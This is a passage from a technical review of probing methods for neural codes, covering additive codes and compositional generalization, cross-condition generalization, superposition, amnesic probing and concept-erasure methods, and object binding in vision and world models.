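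They require the readouts to have three properties. Divisibility means that every combination of values has some possible code, so none is ruled out from the start. Transferability means that a readout trained on any permitted set of scenes is right about all scenes. Stability means that a readout gives the same probabilities for a scene whichever permitted set it was trained on.

The theorem covers properties with two values and readouts trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the loss used in logistic regression. The training sets can follow either of two rules. The first permits any set with just over half of all combinations. The second permits any set made up of one starting scene and, for each property, one scene that differs from it only in that property. With five properties, these sets contain 17 and 6 of the 32 combinations, respectively. With two cubes, both rules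 permit any three of the four scenes.

The proof relies on a known result about gradient descent. When a boundary can separate two classes, training gradually turns the classifier towards the one that is farthest from the nearest training points, called the largest-margin boundary. Stability then requires every training point to be the same distance from this boundary, so the red cube's score is the same in every scene with red on the right, wherever blue is. Moving a given cube must then always shift the code by the same vector, and the weights of that cube's readout must point along it. Since moving the blue cube can't change the red score, blue's vector must be perpendicular to red's.

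When the vectors aren't perpendicular, the readout can fail on a held-out scene, as it does with the strongly overlapping code. In this code, A is (0, 0), B is (0.45, 0.55), C is (0.55, 0.45) and D is (1, 1). If we train the red readout on A, B and D, A is the only example of red on the left. D is further from A than B is, so the boundary with the largest margin runs halfway between A and B. The weights are (0.45, 0.55) and the threshold is about 0.25. The held-out scene C scores 0.495, above the threshold, so the readout wrongly places the red cube on the right. Training on A, B and C instead would have given the right answer for D.

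With the milder overlap of (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), the readout trained on A, B and D classifies C correctly, but C's score is closer to the threshold than A's. This violates only the stability condition. If the vectors were perpendicular, C would get the same score as A.

A different readout could handle even the strong overlap. The weights (−4.5, 5.5) give 1 for B and D and 0 for A and C, because they are perpendicular to blue's vector. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make the general point that a feature's direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probes, but not to their directions. So the word "orthogonal" in the title of Uselis and colleagues' 2026 paper comes from how the readouts are trained and from requiring stability, not from what a linear readout can do. They describe stability as an idealization, and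 they also prove the converse, that an additive code with perpendicular vectors is sufficient under the same training.

They then measured how closely real encoders come to this ideal, using the CLIP and DINO families and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned from captioned images. A sum of one vector per property explained 40 to 60 percent of the variance in the part of the code that linear probes use, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. Directions for different properties had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder, while directions within one property had a similarity of about 0.54.

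For a more direct test, they trained probes on 10 percent of the combinations and tested them on another 10 percent. Encoders with more additive codes did better on the new combinations in all three datasets, and an untrained CLIP-style network did worst on both additivity and accuracy. This fits the theory, but the comparison is between whole models, so better training may make an encoder more additive and more accurate for separate reasons. The probes also worked reasonably well on codes that were far from exactly additive, so approximate transfer doesn't need exact additive structure.

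### Disentangled inputs that fail to combine

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that a network given additive, perpendicular codes often fails to handle new combinations, even if such codes are sufficient for readouts. They skipped the encoder and trained a decoder to draw a blurry spot from its horizontal and vertical positions, using separate neurons for each. The training data included every horizontal and every vertical position, but no spots in a square region in the middle of the image.

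Given a position in the region left out of training, the decoder typically drew several spots in the wrong places, blending training images that shared one of the two coordinates with the target. This happened with several encodings of position, including one neuron per position and a single number per direction. Measurements inside the network showed that its layers gradually mixed the two coordinates again, most visibly around the missing region.

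This doesn't contradict the 2026 theorem, because the two studies involve different outputs. A linear readout of the horizontal position would transfer perfectly from the decoder's input. But a spot's brightness at each pixel is a horizontal profile multiplied by a vertical one, not a sum of the two, so the network has to learn a nonlinear function, and the training images don't determine what that function does in the missing region. In the theorem, all the layers before the last linear one count as part of the encoder. The code that reached the last layers of the failed decoders was no longer cleanly separated, so the theorem doesn't predict success for them.

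Liang and colleagues found two remedies. One gave each coordinate its own image-sized map and penalized complicated maps. The other added training images of single stripes, each showing only one coordinate. A decoder trained on stripes alone drew crossed stripes at combinations it had never seen, and adding a few ordinary spots to the training data made it draw only the crossing. With stripes included, the data needed for 90 percent accuracy grew in proportion to the width of the image, rather than with the cube of the width as it did when the decoder trained on spots alone. The task is a toy one, and the researchers don't claim either remedy would work for large models.

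Additive structure in a world model's encoder output therefore isn't enough to predict how well the model will do on new arrangements, because the dynamics module and the decoder are nonlinear too. The tester can repeat the parallelogram test on the predicted codes and should also measure prediction accuracy on new arrangements, as Saanum and colleagues did for their distributed models.

### Cross-condition generalization

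Neuroscientists have a probe-based version of these tests that needs only a few conditions. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call it cross-condition generalization performance in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They train a linear classifier to read one variable under some conditions, test it under others, and average the results over the possible ways of dividing the conditions. This resembles the test across visual styles, except that the conditions are values of the other variables.

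For the cubes, the tester trains a red probe on scenes with the blue cube on the left and tests it on scenes with the blue cube on the right. On the code with one coordinate per scene, this probe scores 50 percent, which is chance. Training on A, B and C made the probe systematically wrong because red was mostly on the left in those scenes. The balanced division avoids that bias.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded from 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four pictures and had to release or keep holding a button, and the correct responses switched without warning between two sets of rules, or contexts. Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Ordinary classifiers could decode nearly all 35 splits, most of which have no meaning in the task, but classifiers for only a few splits also worked on conditions left out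 of training. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, just after the picture appeared, a classifier trained on all the conditions identified the context with about 90 percent accuracy, but a classifier tested on conditions left out of its training performed at chance.

The same thing happened in an artificial network trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and as above four or not. All 35 ways of splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups of four could be decoded almost perfectly from its last hidden layer, but only the two splits it was trained on transferred.

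Bernardi and colleagues also link transfer to behaviour. Transfer for context was significantly worse, by 0.07 to 0.11, on trials that the monkeys got wrong, while ordinary accuracy did not differ significantly. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because in the two prefrontal areas ordinary accuracy dropped by nearly as much as transfer did (0.06 against 0.07 in one of them), but with about three times the uncertainty.

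Transfer can also fall below chance, which is informative when the conditions are balanced. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (2026), a classifier learned to tell from the activity of human neurons whether a player in a hunting game was on the left or right of the screen. It scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey the player was chasing, but 0.32 on the position of the other prey. The second result means the brain area coded the other prey's position along a direction similar to the one for the player's position, but with the sign reversed. An average of the two scores would have looked like chance.

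Overlap can lower the score on this measure even if the code is perfectly additive. On the strongly overlapping code, a red probe trained only with blue on the left has no training data on the effect of moving blue. When blue moves, the probe's output changes as if the red cube had moved, and it scores 50 percent, the same as on the code with one coordinate per scene. The parallelism score, a second measure from Bernardi and colleagues, distinguishes the two codes. It is the cosine similarity between the direction in which the code changes as red moves from left to right with blue on the left and the corresponding direction with blue on the right. The score is 1 for the strongly overlapping code and 0 for the code with one coordinate per scene.

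If the cubes move independently, whitening an additive code makes the directions that represent them perpendicular and raises its transfer score to 100 percent, so reports should give the parallelism score alongside the transfer score. Both should also be measured at several points in training. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), the neurons that distinguished the contexts in one set of coloured stimuli tended not to do so in the other at the start of learning, but by the end a classifier for context transferred reliably between the two sets.

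### Additive codes that a linear probe can't read

Additive structure doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the parts. Suppose a code has one coordinate, to which the red cube adds 1 and the blue cube adds 2 when they are on the right. Scenes A, B, C and D then have codes 0, 1, 2 and 3. The parallelogram is exact, and no information is missing because each scene has its own value. But the red cube is on the left at 0 and 2 and on the right at 1 and 3, so no threshold separates the two positions. The best linear probe classifies three of the four scenes correctly. A probe trained only on scenes with the blue cube on the left puts its threshold at 0.5, and so classifies the red cube as on the right in both of the other scenes.

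This is a small example of superposition, with two features sharing one coordinate. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between linearly represented concepts, whose weighted sum gives the code, and linearly accessible concepts, which a linear probe can recover. When there are more concepts than coordinates, concepts can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

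Recovery may still be possible if only a few concepts are active at once. A nonlinear method can search for the smallest set of concept directions that adds up to the code. If there are m possible concepts and at most k are active, the number of coordinates needed is roughly

nonlinear: k × ln(m/k)

linear: (k² / ln k) × ln(m/k)

Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that representing a million concepts, with 100 active at once, requires about 920 coordinates for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical language model has 4,096 coordinates per layer, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery.

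The figure of 20,000 is only a rough guide. It assumes a constant factor of one in a lower bound by Garg and colleagues, who leave that factor unspecified. Their proof also requires the permitted error to be larger than √5 × k^1.5 / √m. With these numbers, the error would have to exceed 2.24, which is useless for concepts whose values lie between −1 and 1, so the proof does not cover this example. With ten active concepts, the condition is easily met, and the same formulas give about 115 and 500 coordinates.

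The bound also demands that a linear probe work for every possible set of active concepts, including the least favourable. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks instead how many coordinates are enough for one given set with high probability when the concepts' directions are random. That number grows in proportion to k, not k². The constant matters here too. Without noise, Vompa's sufficient condition is

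coordinates ≥ (2k / ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

where ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of failure. For 100 active concepts out of a million, an error of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, this comes to about 15,300, not far from 20,000.

Vompa's formula is conservative, and a normal approximation better estimates what happens with fewer coordinates. If every active concept has a strength of 1 and the probe counts anything above 0.5 as active, the other concepts add noise with a standard deviation of √(k/d) to each reading, where k is the number of active concepts and d is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, the probes would detect nearly all 100 active concepts but also produce about 700 false positives. With about 9,000 coordinates, they would produce roughly one.

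New combinations make the problem worse, because a probe can rely on concepts having always appeared together in training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated additive codes with more concepts than coordinates and withheld certain combinations from training. The task was to tell whether one concept's strength was above 0.5. With up to 500 concepts, a linear probe on the code was right about 83 percent of the time on the withheld combinations, while a nonlinear search that had to learn the concepts' directions from the data reached 92 percent. Given the true directions, the search reached about 97 percent, even with 10,000 concepts. The additive codes therefore contained nearly all the information, but the linear probe missed part of it. On real language models, the learned search was only slightly better than linear probes, but those tests didn't include new combinations.

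A 50-coordinate code can represent the five blocks without superposition if it stores each position as two numbers, but not if it uses an independent direction for each block in each cell. In the second case, a linear probe for "red block in cell 7" could fail on new arrangements even though the code is perfectly additive. Predicting the code from the positions avoids this problem, because known vectors can be added however much they overlap. If that prediction is accurate for new arrangements and the linear probe still fails, the tester should try a nonlinear search for the blocks' vectors before concluding that the encoder doesn't combine objects.

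## Testing whether the model uses the object information

A linear probe can read the red cube's position from a code even if the rest of the network ignores that position. Similarly, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) made linguistic properties useless for their models' task and found that probes could still read them.

### Information the task doesn't need

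Their models learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs. They made similar datasets in which every subject or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally many ordinary pairs. They then trained probes on separate sentences in which the property did vary. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the codes of one of these models, where guessing would give 50 percent:

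| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied / fixed in training | Random word vectors, property varied / fixed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% / 82.8% | 63.8% / 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% / 78.8% | 68.5% / 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% / 75.5% | 63.9% / 63.8% |

The probes were almost equally accurate whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, but the probes beat chance even when those vectors were random.

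A second experiment used strings of the letters a and b. The task was to tell whether two strings begin with the same letter, and a random half of the strings also contained a c. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the task. Models with smaller codes did the task equally well but kept less information about the c. The 500-coordinate codes for realistic videos are easily large enough to hold similarly irrelevant information.

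### Removing or swapping an object's position

A removal test for the red cube's position in a world model has five steps:

1. Freeze the model and fit linear state probes for the red cube's horizontal and vertical positions.
2. Remove the probes' directions from the code.
3. Train new probes on the edited codes to check that the position is gone.
4. Run the rest of the model on the edited codes and measure its error on its own task, separately for each cube.
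5. Repeat steps 2 and 4 with random directions.

The frame-difference probe can't supply the directions, because its weights apply to absolute differences, which don't correspond to a direction in the code. For a state probe with weights w, Barez and colleagues give the removal formula

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

where h is the original code and h̃ the edited one. It is best to subtract the average code first and add it back afterwards, so that the red cube ends up with an average position and the code stays in its usual range.

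The random removals should remove as much variance as the real one. Matching only the number of directions isn't enough, because a random direction in a 500-coordinate code contains on average 0.2 percent of the variance, while the red cube's position might account for 5 percent. The tester can draw random directions from the leading principal components until the removed variance matches. It is also useful to compare with removing the blue cube's position, which should damage predictions about the blue cube much more than predictions about the red one.

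Swapping keeps the code more realistic than removal does. In the block scenes, where the edge of the grid stops a push, the tester can take the part of the code along the probes' directions from a scene with the red block at the right edge and copy it into the code for a scene with the block in the middle. If the model uses this information, it should then predict that a push to the right won't move the red block. Swapping thus tests whether the information is enough to change the prediction, rather than whether the model needs it, which is what removal tests.

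Both tests can mislead. Some dynamics modules compute a change and add it to the current code, so a position the tester removed will be missing from the predicted code even if the module never used it. The tester should therefore check the computed change instead. The opposite error is also possible, as Barez and colleagues point out, because a model may have a second copy of the information. A probe with an L1 penalty may use only one copy while the dynamics module uses the other, so removing the probe's copy has no effect. The penalty also matters because Emneby and colleagues found that an accurate probe trained without one can point along directions that barely affect the output.

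### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned removal into a systematic test. They studied BERT, a language model with 768 coordinates per word, and removed grammatical properties from its last layer with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the property, removes the directions the classifier uses, trains a new classifier on what is left, and continues until no classifier beats always naming the most common label. Elazar and colleagues then measured how well BERT could still identify the word from the edited code:

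| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
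| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that a probe can read information the model doesn't use. Probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than always guessing the most common label would, but removing the boundary information didn't hurt BERT's performance at all. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property affected performance, though six is a small sample.

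"Idle" here applies only to the last layer. In a version of the test that hid the word, so BERT had to predict it from context, removing phrase boundaries lowered the score by about one point, and removing them from the middle layers lowered it more. The first row is also hard to interpret, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions leaves almost nothing.

As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. If removal deleted only the property, this should restore the model's accuracy. It did for most properties, but for grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 percent, which means the procedure had also deleted other information.

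### When removal deletes the wrong information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe is a poor guide for removing a concept from a representation. Even in a setup designed to favour learning only the concept's features, their probe gave some weight to other features. Removal based on the probe can then delete those other features and leave part of the concept in place.

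Removing a probe's direction can erase information about another object while leaving some information about the target object. Suppose a code for two cubes has one coordinate per cube, with 1 for right and −1 for left, and both cubes are on the same side in every training scene. The maximum-margin probe for the red cube's position weights the two coordinates equally. Removing its direction turns (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), which also erases the blue cube's position. But the codes (1, −1) and (−1, 1) don't change, so the red cube's position is still perfectly readable whenever the cubes are on opposite sides.

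Placing the cubes independently avoids this problem, but overlap between their directions causes a similar one. The table shows what different methods do to the strongly overlapping code, with moves along (0.45, 0.55) for red and (0.55, 0.45) for blue, if the two positions are independent and vary equally:

| Method | Red position afterwards | Blue position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | R² of 0.49 | R² of 0.51 |
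| INLP, two rounds | Gone | Gone |
| Mean projection | Gone | Readable, but a fifth of its original size |
| LEACE | Gone | Unchanged |

The best probe for red has weights perpendicular to blue's direction. Removing the direction of those weights from the code leaves a single number that mixes the two positions almost equally, so the first round of INLP removes only about half of the information about red, and the second removes the rest of the code. Mean projection removes the direction between the average codes for red on the left and red on the right. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes the same direction, but it accounts for how the code varies so that it changes the code as little as possible on average.

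LEACE pays for this by amplifying noise. *Hidden not Deleted*, a paper from September 2026, proves that any linear map which removes one direction and leaves another intact must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions. For the strongly overlapping code, that is a factor of five. For the mild overlap of (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), it is only 1.02.

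### What later methods repaired

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. INLP needed between 240 and 779 directions, and the other two needed between 12 and 45. Each cell gives BERT's word accuracy after removing the property and after removing equally many random directions:

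| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 types | Part of speech, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those results don't show whether BERT uses the property. With the newer methods, targeted removal always did more damage. This still supports the conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the effect is much smaller than it first seemed. Removing grammatical relations reduced performance by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Targeted removal can also do more damage than the random control more easily now, because a few random directions contain little of the code's variance.

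Even a precise method removes some information about whatever is correlated with its target. If the red and blue cubes tend to move together, LEACE removes some information about blue along with red. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduce SPLICE, which removes one property and exactly preserves the code's covariance with a second property that the tester names in advance. They also prove that methods which remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if someone then trains a new linear classifier without regularization. The differences between such methods matter when the rest of the model stays frozen, as it must in a causal test. In the overlapping code, for example, mean projection shrinks the blue signal, which a new classifier could scale back up but a frozen dynamics module can't.

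All these guarantees concern linear classifiers, but a dynamics module is usually nonlinear and might recover a position that no linear probe can find. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) removes nonlinear traces by projecting the code onto fewer dimensions. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the property harder to recover, but is likely to remove more of the other information too. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) instead changes the code in small steps guided by a classifier, restricting each step to directions in which the codes of natural inputs vary. This restriction should reduce the risk that a model fails merely because the edited code is unlike any it has processed before.

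### Whether two patches belong to the same object

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, combined probing with an intervention on object information in large vision models. Their probes used the vectors of two image patches, x and y, to predict whether the patches belong to the same object in photographs from the ADE20K dataset. They compared several forms:

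- **Linear:** w · x + w · y + b.
- **Diagonal quadratic:** the sum of wᵢxᵢyᵢ over the coordinates, plus b.
- **Full quadratic:** xᵀWy + b, where W is a symmetric matrix, so that any coordinate of one patch can interact with any coordinate of the other.
- **Pointwise:** predict each patch's object class or object identity separately, then compare the predictions.

The full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. It beat the diagonal version, which suggests that the information is spread over combinations of coordinates. It also beat the class-based version, which suggests that the model distinguishes objects within a class, such as two cars.

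Li and colleagues also infer from the linear probe's poor results that the model represents the relation quadratically. This doesn't follow, because the linear probe would fail on almost any code. If it scores each patch of object A as *a* and each patch of object B as *b*, then two patches of A score 2*a*, two patches of B score 2*b*, and a mixed pair scores *a* + *b*. The mixed pair's score is always halfway between the other two, so no threshold can separate "same" from "different", even if a linear probe could identify the object in every patch.

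Accuracy depended heavily on how the model was trained. Always answering "different" gave 72.6 percent accuracy, and using a threshold on the distance between the two vectors gave 77.2 percent.

| Model | Training method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | Matching the codes of different views of an image | 86.7% |
| DINOv2, base | Same | 87.5% |
| DINOv2, large | Same | 90.2% |
| DINOv2, giant | Same | 88.8% |
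| Supervised ViT, large | Image labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP, large | Matching images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE, large | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% |

MAE's low score is good evidence that the architecture alone doesn't produce the result.

To see where the information lies, Li and colleagues made an image of four identical red cars, each cut into patches in the same way. They subtracted the vector of each patch in one car from the vectors of the matching patches in the other three. The differences formed three clusters, one per car, which were linearly separable in the first three principal components. They conclude that the information occupies a low-dimensional subspace. But the centres of any three clusters fit into three dimensions, so the notable finding is how tight the clusters were. The cars also differed only in position, so the clusters may reflect where each car is rather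 than a separate marker for each object. In later layers, the model increasingly treated the identical cars as one object as information about patch position faded.

The probe's matrix was used to isolate the part of each patch's vector that carries the same-object information in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. Shuffling this part among an image's patches lowered accuracy, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 35.1 to 28.2 percent at outlining individual objects and from 44.1 to 39.2 percent at labelling regions by class. DINOv2's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing this part of each patch's vector with the average for the patch's true object raised accuracy at outlining objects from 35.1 to 37.0 percent.

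The rise in the training loss bears most directly on whether the model uses the object information, because the other tests retrained the layer that draws the outlines. But shuffling an equally large random part of the vectors might raise the loss just as much, and Li and colleagues don't report that control. The improvement from true object averages is unsurprising, since the averages add information from human-drawn outlines. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between object binding and performance on other tasks.

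Matching patches is also a different task from identifying which object changed. Suppose a model marks one cube's patches with (1, 0) and the other's with (0, 1), but assigns the two marks at random in each scene. A quadratic probe can match the patches perfectly by multiplying their marks, but no probe can identify the red cube from the marks. Conversely, a single code for the whole frame can reveal which cube moved without showing which pixels belong to it. The pairwise probe therefore suits scenes in which "object 3" has no fixed meaning, but its accuracy can't replace a frame-difference score.

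### Better codes and better plans

Two studies from 2026 compare many encoders to see whether more readable or better separated codes lead to better behaviour. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study a training method that gives successive frames similar codes while keeping the codes as a whole normally distributed. They prove that if the true factors are independent and normally distributed, and change in a certain random way, the best code is a rotation of those factors. Rotation preserves distances, so a planner that minimizes the distance to a goal will choose the same actions in this code as in the true state.

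Klindt and colleagues tested this on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. They trained some encoders on random, normally distributed joint angles and others on recordings of a trained controller. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal positions, they drew a straight line between the two positions' codes, looked up the images with the nearest codes along it, and measured how far the joints would have to travel to follow those images. With the encoder trained on random angles, this distance was about as short as when planning with the true angles. Across encoders, the distance fell steadily as linear recovery of the true state improved.

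The encoders trained on recordings show why a state probe's score may not be enough. In the best one, probes recovered the two joint angles with R² of 0.80 and 0.78, but the angles explained only half of the code's variance, and plans made in the code visibly departed from the direct path. However, the test nearly restates the theorem, because a straight line in a code stays straight in the true state if the two are linearly related. The test also uses one arm rather than several objects, and it doesn't include a learned model of what actions do.

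*Better Slots, Better Worlds* addresses object separation more directly. The researchers saved a slot encoder at several points in its training, trained the same kind of dynamics module on each version, and used the same planner to push the T-shaped block to a goal. Planning success rose as the slots' masks matched the true objects more closely (r = 0.96), then levelled off once the masks were good. In a second task, in which a robot arm moves a small cube, success levelled off early. The large arm dominates the mask score, so the score barely reflects how well the slots capture the cube, which matters for the task.

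Planning didn't strictly require well-separated slots. The planner succeeded 84.7 percent of the time with them and 74.7 percent with VideoSAUR's poorly separated slots. That second figure rose to 85.3 percent when the model also received the agent's own position and learned to predict hidden slots from the others.

A correlation like this can show that a measure helps pick the best version of an encoder, at least among versions trained in the same way. It can't show that separation causes the better plans, because later versions have had more training, which may improve the masks and also make the slots more informative, more stable over time or less noisy. It also doesn't show whether any particular model uses the information that the score measures. Results can differ between kinds of models, as with the auto-encoder that reconstructed scenes better from a less separable code.

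Rotating the codes would be a more direct test of separation. The researchers could take the best encoder and mix its slots together with a fixed random rotation. They could then train one new dynamics module on the rotated codes and another of the same design on the original codes, giving each module the code as a single undivided input. Both versions contain the same information and have the same distances between frames, so a large gap in planning success would have to come from how the information is arranged.

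### The case for linear probes

Not every claim needs a causal test. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four things people often mean when they say a network or a brain represents something: its internal state carries information, the information is relevant to a goal, its format is easy to use, and the system actually uses it. Linear decoding tests whether the format is easy to use, which is what researchers choose weak probes to measure.

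For an encoder, the corresponding claim is that a later layer or a new module could easily use the information. This claim is fair, and a linear state probe supports it directly because the probe is itself a simple module that uses the code. The frame-difference probe supports a slightly weaker version because its input is the absolute difference between two codes. A module with both codes could compute this difference with one layer of ReLUs, since |a − b| = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a), and then identify the changed object with a linear layer.

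Whether information is usable depends on the system that reads it. Baker and colleagues note that linear decoding may be too strict a standard, because even single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or too generous, because real neurons connect to only a few others and can't form every weighted sum. Similarly, a linear probe's success on 500 coordinates is weak evidence that a system with access to only ten of them could use the information.

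Ravichander and colleagues also accept that probes are informative when someone plans to reuse a code for another purpose. For example, an engineer attaching a linear controller to a frozen encoder needs to know how accurately the controller can read the red cube's position from the code in the scenes the robot will face. Whether the original model used that position doesn't affect how well the controller works.
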